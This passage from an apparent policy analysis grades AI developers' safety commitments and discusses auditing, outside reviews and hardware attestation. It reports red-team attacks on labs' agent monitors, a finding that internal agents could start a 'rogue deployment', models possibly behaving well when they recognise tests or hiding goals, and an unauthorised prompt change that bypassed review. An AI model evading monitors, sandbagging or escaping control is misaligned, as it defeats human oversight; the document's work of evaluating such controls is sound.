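The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also describes self-policing as one of the accord's terms. According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

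The original accord had no deadlines, but in early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | Commitment | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Procedural |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Procedural |
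| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Procedural |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Procedural |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of directors to check compliance | Intention |

The companies committed to these dates voluntarily, but the dates are more definite than much of what the companies' frameworks contain, and anyone can check in January whether a company has announced a roadmap. The accord also goes further than California's SB 53 in one respect, because the law requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't require them to hire one.

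The roadmaps could matter most, since they are supposed to cover technical controls specifically. But each company writes its own minimum standards, and the published commitments don't require any particular control of every company. They also don't set a date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who hasn't yet examined anything.

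## The grades side by side across developers

Under the White House accord, each company writes its own minimum standards, so comparing developers still means comparing what each has published. The table below applies the five-step enforcement scale to seven kinds of commitment at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each grade is for the strongest control the company has described, whether or not its framework promises to keep that control.

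| Commitment | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | Enforced with a bypass, reported: two people approve access, with some exceptions | Enforced with a bypass, reported: outbound connections closed by default | Intention, promised: recommended security levels, few named mechanisms |
| Misuse of released models | Enforced with a bypass, checked for jailbreaks but only reported for coverage: blocking classifiers | Enforced with a bypass, reported: two-stage biology filter | Procedural, promised: someone must accept a safety case |
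| Internal containment | Enforced with a bypass, reported: classifier stops escape attempts during tests | Enforced with a bypass, reported: isolated clusters and Control Room | Intention, promised: sandboxes appear only as an example |
| Capability testing | Procedural, reported: staff run the tests, once three days late | Procedural, reported: high scores prompt a review | Procedural, reported: waived for low-risk releases |
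| Release and pause decisions | Procedural, reported: two officers approve risk reports | Procedural, reported: chief executive or delegate decides | Procedural, promised: unnamed body decides |
| Reporting | Procedural, promised: staff choose who receives a complaint | Procedural, promised: company must investigate complaints | Procedural, promised: California law requires a staff channel |
| Amendment | Procedural, reported: board vote and public log | Procedural, promised: chief executive or delegate can decide | Procedural, reported: dated versions, with a 30-day limit set by law |

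None of the 21 cells is graded "enforced". Six are enforced with a bypass, 13 are procedural and two are intentions. The first six are all in the top three rows, where the forbidden act happens on a computer that the company or its cloud partner controls. The other four rows depend on people testing, deciding, complaining or voting, and software could do only part of that work.

Anthropic and OpenAI get the same grade in every row, but Anthropic has published more about who can access its weights and how its classifiers failed, while OpenAI has published more about stopping a model that misbehaves during research. Only one of the 21 cells, Anthropic's on misuse, is supported by an outside check.

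Google's two "intention" grades may reflect its disclosure more than its security, and publishing more could raise both without any change to its systems.

If the table graded only what companies commit to in their frameworks, five of the six cells marked "enforced with a bypass" would get a lower grade, because the companies report those controls but don't commit to keeping them. The sixth, for Anthropic's classifiers, would keep its grade because Anthropic's current policy names them in its plan for biological and chemical weapons.

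### Five more frameworks

Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA also publish frameworks. Amazon published its framework for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) dates from the same year. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has the same title as OpenAI's, dates from February 2026. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* followed in April and xAI's framework (xAI, 2026) in June.

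The next table pairs the most technically specific commitment in each document with the vaguest one.

| Developer | Most specific | Grade | Vaguest | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | If a model does well on simple hacking tests, "such deployment will not be implemented" before harder tests | Procedural, promised | Protecting the weights of Critical models as far as is "commercially practicable" | Intention, promised |
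| xAI | "encryption of model weights, role-based access controls" | Enforced with a bypass, reported | In an emergency, xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | Intention, promised |
| Microsoft | For High-risk models, "Model weights are encrypted" | Enforced with a bypass, promised | "We are studying and progressing methods" to address loss of control | Intention, promised |
| Amazon | "no human access is possible" to the hardware layer beneath its cloud servers | Enforced, checked | Dangerous models will get "appropriate safeguards" | Intention, promised |
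| NVIDIA | Access to the weights of frontier-level models limited to "essential personnel" | Procedural, promised | Engineering teams "are permitted to deploy controls that are relevant to their products" | Intention, promised |

Meta has the most precise trigger of the five. It gives each model a set of simple hacking exercises and calculates a "pass@10" score, the chance of solving an exercise at least once in ten attempts. If the score reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the model High and delays deployment until it has run more realistic tests. A model that solves an exercise in only 13% of independent attempts would score 75% on it, so the trigger is fairly cautious. Software could enforce this rule, because scoring and deployment both happen on Meta's computers. Meta also requires a risk review for launches, but it doesn't say whether its release system blocks a launch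 that skipped the review.

Meta's example for biology is less cautious. It would require a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% of the time under typical adversarial attacks. At 40%, an attacker with three independent attempts would get at least one unsafe answer about 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). Meta says it may require more of riskier models.

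Meta promises tighter access controls on the weights of both High and Critical models. It limits this promise to what is technically feasible and commercially practicable only for Critical models, so the commitment is weaker for the more dangerous models.

Meta also changed its response to a Critical rating. In its earlier framework, Meta promised that if it could not mitigate the risk of such a model, "we will stop development". In the change log for the April version, "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations". The revision also made the High and Critical ratings easier to reach, since a model now needs only to contribute substantially to a catastrophic scenario, whereas before it had to be uniquely necessary. More models should therefore trigger safeguards, but Meta can keep developing a Critical one if it judges the risk acceptable.

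xAI reports its weight controls as already in place. Encryption and role-based access can both block a thief, but xAI doesn't say who assigns the roles or whether one administrator can grant access alone. It also lists real-time monitoring against unauthorised transfers, which counts as detected unless the monitor can cut a transfer off. The company mentions SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an outside auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. It doesn't give the findings or say whether the audits covered model weights, so the evidence level stays at "reported".

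xAI's June framework has no numerical limit on risk and refers to risk tiers without publishing them. The August 2025 version (xAI, 2025) described "quantitative thresholds" that the company might use, including the limit on lying that it later argued didn't apply to its coding model. Under the June framework, an outsider could no longer catch xAI exceeding a limit the way critics did in 2025.

Microsoft's promise to encrypt weights is easy to check for anyone with access. Encryption protects against a stolen drive, but a server normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so security depends largely on who controls the keys and the server. Microsoft also promises to limit access to the weights of its most capable models mainly to core research, safety and security teams. For models rated Critical, it says only that the requirements "will likely include" measures such as tamper-resistant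 workstations and physical limits on bandwidth.

Microsoft added loss of control to its list of tracked dangers in February 2026. It has not yet set risk levels for this danger, though it has them for weapons and cyberattacks. The company is firmer about stopping than Meta is. If it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it promises to pause development and deployment until it can. Executives or their delegates make the final decision on deployment, and Microsoft describes no mechanism that would hold a model back, so the promise to pause is procedural.

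Among these eight developers, only Amazon has a control with a good claim to the top grade. Its cloud servers run on Nitro, a system Amazon designed so that the staff who operate the machines cannot log in to the Nitro components or the main system board. Every change to Amazon's code must involve two people, which makes it harder for one engineer to remove the restriction. Amazon also cites outside reviews of the design, including a public report by the security firm NCC Group. A design review is weaker evidence than a test of the servers running today, but most controls in this field have less evidence behind them.

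Amazon's Nitro system protects the weights from people who run the data centre, but not from Amazon's model engineers, who get access by belonging to a permission group and logging in with a hardware token. This access control is graded "enforced with a bypass" because Amazon doesn't say whether one person acting alone can add a member to the group.

Amazon's release rules are much less specific than its security appendix. A model that crosses a danger threshold can't be publicly deployed until it has "appropriate" safeguards, and senior leadership decides whether they are good enough. An internal model could cross the threshold without triggering this rule. Amazon does appear to use the process. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes applying it to one of the company's reasoning models, which raises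 the evidence level for Amazon's testing to "reported".

NVIDIA is a special case because, according to Simkin and colleagues, it has no frontier models in development. They don't require particular controls because they consider it "infeasible" to match controls to risks and enforce them across so many kinds of model. This is a fair point for a company whose AI products range from image classifiers to systems built into robots and vehicles. It is less persuasive for the few models in the highest risk category, where a short list of compulsory controls might be enough.

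NVIDIA scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying points for likelihood, severity and how hard the hazard is to observe. Its worked example starts at 49 and falls to 5 after three controls. The two highest possible scores on the published scale are 48 and 64, so it can't produce 49. The error is only in a template, but it shows that risk scores still depend on people to calculate and check them. NVIDIA also says an independent committee should approve the assessment for a frontier model, and this approval is a procedural control.

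### The change to Grok's instructions

xAI lists system prompts among its safeguards. These are standing instructions that a model receives along with a user's messages, and xAI uses them to enforce its basic policy on refusing requests. Anyone who can edit the prompt can therefore weaken a safeguard without touching the weights.

This happened at xAI in May 2025. According to a statement the company posted on X, someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of its Grok bot at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change added an instruction to give a particular answer on a political subject, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the change violated its policies and circumvented its code review for prompts.

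The company announced three fixes: publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, adding checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and setting up a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that automated systems missed.

xAI's original review was at best enforced with a bypass, because a change reached the public without being reviewed. The new checks would count as enforced if xAI's systems blocked every unreviewed change and no single person could override them. The monitoring team counts as detected. Publishing the prompts also helps with detection, since outsiders can notice a strange instruction, but only if the published text matches the prompts Grok is running.

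The stronger checks were only "promised" when xAI announced them. The company's 2026 framework still relies on system prompts but doesn't specify who reviews changes to them. This omission is striking because xAI has already had the failure that a review rule should prevent.

### What other scorings measure

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of the documents themselves. The team, from the research organisation SaferAI, scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They give supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

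Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best developer on every criterion would have scored 51%. The gap between that company and the median was widest for governance, where it would have scored 75% and the median was 20%. Anthropic's score predates the 2026 rewrite of its policy, so it doesn't apply to the current version.

Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. This matters for the procedural grades in the first table because, when no mechanism would flag a skipped step, an internal auditor is one of the few people inside the company whose job is to notice it. Microsoft's current framework mentions independent internal audit, but not what the auditors examine or how often.

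Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a written commitment may not reflect what a company does, and that they measured the presence of commitments rather than their quality. A company could therefore earn credit for a two-person rule without showing whether software enforces it, and would earn none for an excellent technical control that it never mentioned.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also looks at conduct. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators, which range from safety benchmarks to whistleblowing policies. Seven experts graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The indicators within an area had no fixed weights, and not every expert graded every area.

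| Developer | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |

The index doesn't cover Microsoft, Amazon or NVIDIA. Its evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, before Anthropic disclosed its missing classifiers, and before xAI's current framework took effect.

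One indicator, whether a company has technical controls to detect and prevent misaligned behaviour during internal use, comes close to measuring enforcement. But the experts combined it with strategy and research in a single grade for "existential safety", and no company got more than a D+. The Future of Life Institute also says that it can't assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this, and that it has to assume their official reports are truthful. It recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, which would change who makes a decision without adding a mechanism to enforce it.

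A third scoring measures whether companies kept earlier promises. In 2023, leading developers made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half.

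Scores for weight security were much lower, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%. The study measured public evidence, so these figures may not reflect actual security. A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it could score the same as one that left its weights on an open server.

Publishing more raises a company's score in all three scorings and, to some extent, its enforcement grades. Only the enforcement grades assess, for each commitment, what would happen if an employee forgot or ignored the rule. This requires details companies seldom publish, such as who can grant an exemption and whether a system can run without approval. The other scorings cover things the enforcement grades leave out, such as whether a company looks for unfamiliar risks or how its models perform on safety tests, so a company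 could reasonably rank high on one and low on another.

### Where careful graders could disagree

Graders would probably disagree most about which control should represent a whole row. Grading the strongest one favours companies that have built at least one good mechanism. A grader who considers how an attacker would get in would grade the weakest route instead. Anthropic's protection against misuse would then have been graded procedural for 11 months, because contractors on its feedback platforms faced only their employers' hiring checks.

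Graders could also differ over what to assume when a company doesn't say who can switch a control off. OpenAI's Control Room refuses requests when it breaks down or someone disables it, so a more generous grader might call it enforced unless critics can show a way around it. The same grader could leave Google's internal containment ungraded instead of calling it an intention. The Future of Life Institute credits Google for commitments on monitoring and for covering internal deployment, which would support a "procedural" grade if those commitments name specific actions.

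Amazon's top grade could be challenged as too high. It depends on reading the two-person rule for code as one that Amazon's tools enforce. If the rule is only a policy, one engineer might be able to weaken Nitro, and the grade would fall to "enforced with a bypass". Someone could also object that Nitro is a general cloud product, not a safety commitment. Amazon's best entry would then be the permission groups and hardware tokens.

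Graders could also disagree about the evidence levels. One might mark Anthropic's amendment process as "checked" because anyone can compare the public change log with the old and new texts of the policy. Another might mark it as "reported" because the public can't see whether the board voted or consulted the Trust.

Some of these disputes would disappear if companies disclosed who can turn off each control without anyone else's approval. Readers would still have to choose between grading a company by its strongest control and grading it by its weakest route, because that depends on whether they want to know what the company has managed to build or where an attacker would get in.

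## What auditors and outside reviewers can check

Readers of a framework rarely learn who can switch a control off, but an auditor with access to the company's systems can find out and check whether anyone has done so. Auditors normally test whether a control would do its job if it worked as described (design), whether the company has installed it (existence), and whether it kept working throughout the period under review (operation).

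### Testing a control

For example, Anthropic requires a second person to approve access to model weights. To test the design, an auditor would look for gaps in the approval system, such as engineers being able to approve their own requests from another account. To test existence, the auditor would inspect the settings on the live system, then request the weights without an approver and see whether access is blocked. To test operation, the auditor would list every time someone opened the weights in the past year and check that each one was approved. The list should come from the storage system's logs, because the approval system records only the requests made through it.

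A well-designed control can still fail in operation, as Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did on its human-feedback platforms. SOC 2 audits therefore come in two types. A Type I report covers only the design of controls on a single date, while the Type II evaluations that xAI mentions cover how well controls worked over a period. The company decides which systems the report covers, so a clean report may not cover the machines that hold the model weights.

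The right evidence depends on the grade a control is supposed to deserve.

| Grade | What the auditor examines | What counts against the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced | Live settings, and attempts to break the rule, including by an administrator acting alone | Any attempt that succeeds |
| Enforced with a bypass | The same, plus a record of every use of the bypass | An attempt that succeeds without the bypass |
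| Detected | Planted violations, and how long the alert and the response take | No alert, or an alert nobody answers |
| Procedural | Records from the time, and interviews with the people involved | Missing or backdated records |
| Intention | Nothing definite | Nothing could |

Interviews are poor evidence that a mechanism works. If an auditor had asked Anthropic's staff in 2025 whether the classifiers screened all traffic, the staff would probably have said yes in good faith. The auditor would have learned far more by sending a harmless test message on a banned subject through each route to the model.

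Auditors have to rely on records and interviews to check procedures. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. Interviews help show whether a procedure affects decisions, such as whether a release committee ever sends a model back.

Companies use some procedures so rarely that an auditor can check every case. A company might approve a dozen releases in a year, and the auditor could read all the approvals. An auditor couldn't check every request a classifier handles, because there are far too many to read.

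### What a sample can miss

Suppose 1% of requests bypass a classifier, and an auditor picks 300 requests at random. Each has a 99% chance of having been screened, so the chance that all 300 were screened is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The auditor therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one request that bypassed the classifier.

If the auditor finds no bypasses, the bypass rate is probably below 1%, but that may not be low enough. On a service with 10 million requests a day, a rate of 0.9% would leave 90,000 requests unscreened each day. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bypass, the auditor would need to check about 3,000 requests if the rate were 0.1%, and about 30,000 if it were 0.01%.

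These figures hold only if every request could have ended up in the sample. If the auditor draws from a list that omits the platform where the classifier is off, a sample of any size will miss the problem. Even when the list includes that platform, a random sample can miss it if it is small. If it carries 0.01% of all traffic, a random sample of 300 requests has only a 3% chance of including one from it.

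Auditors can easily cover small platforms by sampling each one separately, because a single request is enough to reveal that the classifier is off for a whole platform. Confirming that the list of platforms is complete is harder, because the people who wrote it may have left out a platform they also forgot to protect. An auditor can compare the list with records that staff keep for other reasons, such as bills, access keys and the inventory of servers that load the model.

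Software could also compare every request with the classifier's log, which would make sampling unnecessary. This works only if the record of requests is independent of that log. At Anthropic, one setting had turned off both blocking and logging, so an auditor who looked only at flagged requests would have found nothing wrong.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

METR has published outside reviews of Anthropic's safety claims, but it is careful about the word "audit". In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it wrote that its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic should not be considered an audit of GPT-4 or Claude. Non-disclosure agreements covered that work, so METR had no right to tell outsiders what it had found, and it lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

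The later reviews are more substantial. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses the information provided and the quality of the reasoning for each major claim, and separately states whether METR agrees with it. This format is useful because a reviewer can accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it.

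METR largely did that here. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, though it found significant problems in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of what the model could do on its own was a small survey of employees, which METR didn't trust to catch worrying new abilities. The model might also have behaved well in some tests because it recognised them as tests. METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's assessment.

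Through its access, METR also learned details that a reader of the report couldn't have known. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for ones that might reward power-seeking, and told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. Staff had then done a basic check by hand of whether those environments looked more worrying than the others, which reassured METR considerably.

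METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, was more critical. METR concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report, even with the changes Anthropic later planned, didn't adequately support the claim that the risk from models automating research was very low. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Given only the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed.

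One miscounted answer is a small error, but it matters more in a small survey, and it had passed Anthropic's own approval process. The reviews are good evidence that outsiders catch errors. But they mostly examine arguments, as commitments such as "keep the risk low" require, and a reviewer can find an argument persuasive without knowing whether a particular classifier was running.

### Attacks on the monitors

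METR has come closer to a conventional test of controls by attacking them, and its *Updates* page describes two such exercises. In the first, published in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring and securing its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors for misaligned behaviour.

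The monitors they attacked count as "checked", but a checked control may still be inadequate. Neither exercise shows how much of the company's activity the monitors cover, and the results apply only to the systems as they were during those three weeks.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs without people knowing (*Progress Report*, 2026). This is more outside scrutiny than Google's framework alone would suggest, but the exercise was a pilot and assessed overall risk rather than individual commitments.

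### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the July version's threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. Software can't decide whether this has happened, so outsiders depend on the company's judgement and its description of the evidence.

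Anthropic acknowledged in the public version of its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

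METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the public report had understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate, since the figure was 1.97, but a reader would probably have assumed that Anthropic was some way from the threshold and could not have learned otherwise from the report. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed their early-warning threshold.

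METR published that review on 5 November together with a much larger investigation of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took over eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised METR.

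Readers can examine only part of the case for this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The main public evidence is a benchmark index, on which Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4, and METR gives more than one possible reason for the difference. Readers have good grounds to accept METR's conclusion if they trust METR, but they can't check it by repeating the work.

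Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. The company and its reviewers thus came fairly close to agreement, about three months after a public report had given a different impression.

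### The Trust's unused power

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report under an April policy update, which also entitled it to regular briefings. The Next Web and thezvi both reported that the Trust had not requested one, and thezvi thinks it should next time.

METR reviewed two parts of that report anyway, so the Trust may have seen little need to request a review. But METR didn't review the chapter on biological weapons, where Anthropic disclosed the missing classifiers and corrected its risk rating. That chapter would have been a good place for the Trust to start. The Trust would also be a better client for reviewers than the company's managers, who have more to lose from an unfavourable review.

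### Internal audit, compliance reviews and levels of assurance

METR's reviews depend on separate agreements, and several researchers have proposed a more regular arrangement. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a permanent team that reports directly to the board, as is normal in banks and listed companies. Its model-level audits would examine dangerous abilities and classifiers, its system-level audits would examine access controls, logging and weight security, and its governance-level audits would examine committees, release gates and powers to override them.

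Audit findings would go out of date at different speeds. A test of a classifier can lose its value as soon as someone invents a new jailbreak, while an audit of who can override a decision should stay accurate until the company changes its rules. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a report from a yearly audit could be three models out of date before the next audit. They consider quarterly, continuous and ad hoc audits as alternatives, but more frequent audits would take more of the safety teams' time.

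An internal auditor can see more than an outside one and is less likely to leak it, but still works for the company. A board that wants both kinds of auditor could employ a chief auditor and hire outside specialists for particular jobs, which Gomez and colleagues call co-sourcing. Unless the team reports directly to the board, it could easily end up giving its findings to the people responsible for the problems it found.

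Homewood and colleagues proposed in 2025 that outsiders review whether a company complies with its own safety framework. Gomez and colleagues, citing that group's work, found little evidence that existing outside checks covered compliance. Anthropic has since promised a roughly annual review of whether it followed its main procedures. Such reviews are well suited to procedural commitments, because reviewers can check whether a required report exists. But a vague framework will pass more easily than a precise one, because a company can't fail to comply with an intention. Reviewers could partly correct for this by listing the commitments they found too vague to test.

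In 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for how thorough a check is, ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Other METR staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's data, so the two outside checks deserve very different amounts of confidence.

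### Who should do the auditing

Under the White House accord, six companies have until 31 December to hire an external auditor, as Stan reported. The accord doesn't define who is qualified. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks, and still advertise a favourable report. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, and independent checks on the auditors' own work.

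Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. In another November commentary, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan calls for rules for auditors under the accord, partly to protect careful firms from being undercut by careless ones. Sullivan is a vice-president at A-LIGN, which also sells security audits, according to A-LIGN's *Patrick Sullivan* page. Both firms would benefit from rules that favour established auditors, and strict accreditation might exclude research groups that are better at breaking AI systems. The details of any rules they propose therefore deserve close scrutiny, but Desai's examples of bad audits are realistic, and nothing in the accord would prevent such audits.

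Bramwell (2026) argues in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the state's AI safety law requires an audit by a profession that doesn't exist. But Gomez and colleagues expect ordinary security auditors' skills to transfer well to access controls and logs, while tests of dangerous abilities need scarce specialists. Desai accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess everything. The obvious solution is to divide the work, with an accounting firm checking that every release had an approval and a group like METR checking whether the tests behind each approval were any good.

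Independence is harder to arrange. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November investigation, but it used Anthropic's models for free during the work. METR discloses that several AI companies have given it access and tokens. It has raised commitments of around $71 million, so it has the money to keep operating if it displeases a developer. But it still needs the developer to grant access, and a reviewer who expects to return next year has a reason to soften its criticism.

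The terms of access have differed between reviews. For the pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it. For the October review of the misalignment chapter, Anthropic could veto publication. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

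There is no sign that Anthropic has used such a veto, but a vetoed review would leave no public trace, so readers can't tell whether the published reviews are typical. The November terms were better because METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for future work, after an Anthropic announcement about independent evaluators.

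### Does disclosure help attackers?

Companies have a good reason to keep some details of their controls private, because publishing everything an auditor needs could weaken those controls. If Anthropic published the speed limit on data leaving its network, a thief would know how long a theft would take and how much to compress the weights. Attackers could use a full account of a classifier's blind spots to get past it.

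The usual proposal is to show auditors the details in confidence and publish only the conclusions. Gomez and colleagues suggest limiting the risk through measures such as tiers of access, time limits, and a "clean room" where auditors can examine material without taking it away. Sharing details with an auditor still gives attackers another target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its public systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

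Confidential access also requires someone to judge what stays secret. METR has considered the scope of each redaction, the company's stated reason, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing text affects any disagreement. It found five redactions in the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and thought that publishing them would have harmed Anthropic's interests somewhat without helping the public understand the risk much better, though part of one passage could have been public. METR (2025) also found the redactions in an earlier Anthropic report justified on balance.

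The November redactions are harder to defend on security grounds, because Anthropic's stated aim was to avoid helping other AI developers. Anthropic has a legitimate commercial interest in withholding this information, and a faster race could also be dangerous. But the redacted evidence bears on how soon AI might largely take over AI research, which matters to many people besides competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary for getting the report at all, but wants Congress to see the full version and endorses a suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic.

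Much of the information readers need to grade a company's controls would be of little use to an attacker. A company could publish how many people can switch off a control on their own, what share of traffic it covers, and when an outsider last tried to break it. Even an unflattering coverage figure, such as 98%, wouldn't tell an attacker which traffic is uncovered.

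## What cryptography and hardware could prove

Readers have to take METR's November estimate largely on trust. For some controls, cryptography and special hardware could let outsiders use their own computers to check part of what they now take on trust.

Most of the methods use hashes, or file fingerprints, and digital signatures, the same tools as in the hypothetical release gate. If a company published the hash of a test report today and the report itself next year, anyone could confirm that nobody had edited the report in between. But publishing a program's hash doesn't show that the company's servers are running that program.

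### Remote attestation

Remote attestation can show which program a server is running. It relies on confidential computing, which keeps a program and its data in a protected area of a processor that the rest of the machine can't read. The process has four steps:

1. The company publishes a program and its hash.
2. A server loads the program into the protected area, and the hardware computes the hash of what it loaded. Engineers call this hash a measurement.
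3. The hardware signs the measurement with a secret key, along with a random number from the verifier, so that the server can't reuse an old signature. NVIDIA fuses such a key into each of its Blackwell chips during manufacturing and never exposes it to software.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the measurement with the published hash. If either check fails, the verifier refuses to send anything to the server.

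The published hash is useful only if someone can connect it to source code that people have read. Whoever compiles that code into a program could secretly add a leak. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) therefore suggests reproducible builds, in which everyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical program and can compare hashes.

These protections slow the chips only slightly. NVIDIA reports that its chips process requests at up to 98% of their normal speed with the protections on, though that is the company's own best-case figure.

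### Giving the key only to approved software

Pattern Labs, a security firm now called Irregular, worked with Anthropic on a design that uses attestation to protect model weights. The weights are encrypted in ordinary storage, and a separate key service holds the key. To load the model, the program in a server's protected area sends the key service a signed measurement and a temporary public key. The service checks the measurement, then encrypts the weights' key so that only that program can decrypt it. An engineer who copies the encrypted file can't use it, and a request for the key from the engineer's laptop fails because the laptop isn't running the approved program.

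Attestation would strengthen the commitment to prevent weight theft on the servers that answer customers, where two-person approval is weakest, because a server can attest to its software in a fraction of a second.

If one administrator can edit the key service's rules, an attacker who took over that account could still grant themselves the key "with a simple policy edit", according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. Running the key service inside a protected area too would prevent this, and they read RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring it. Someone must also remove old programs from the approved list, because a retired version with a known flaw would otherwise still get the key.

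Attestation can't prove that no other copy of the weights exists. The 2025 design covers only the stage when a model answers requests. During training, the weights may exist unencrypted elsewhere, and one careless backup would defeat the design.

### Apple's public log

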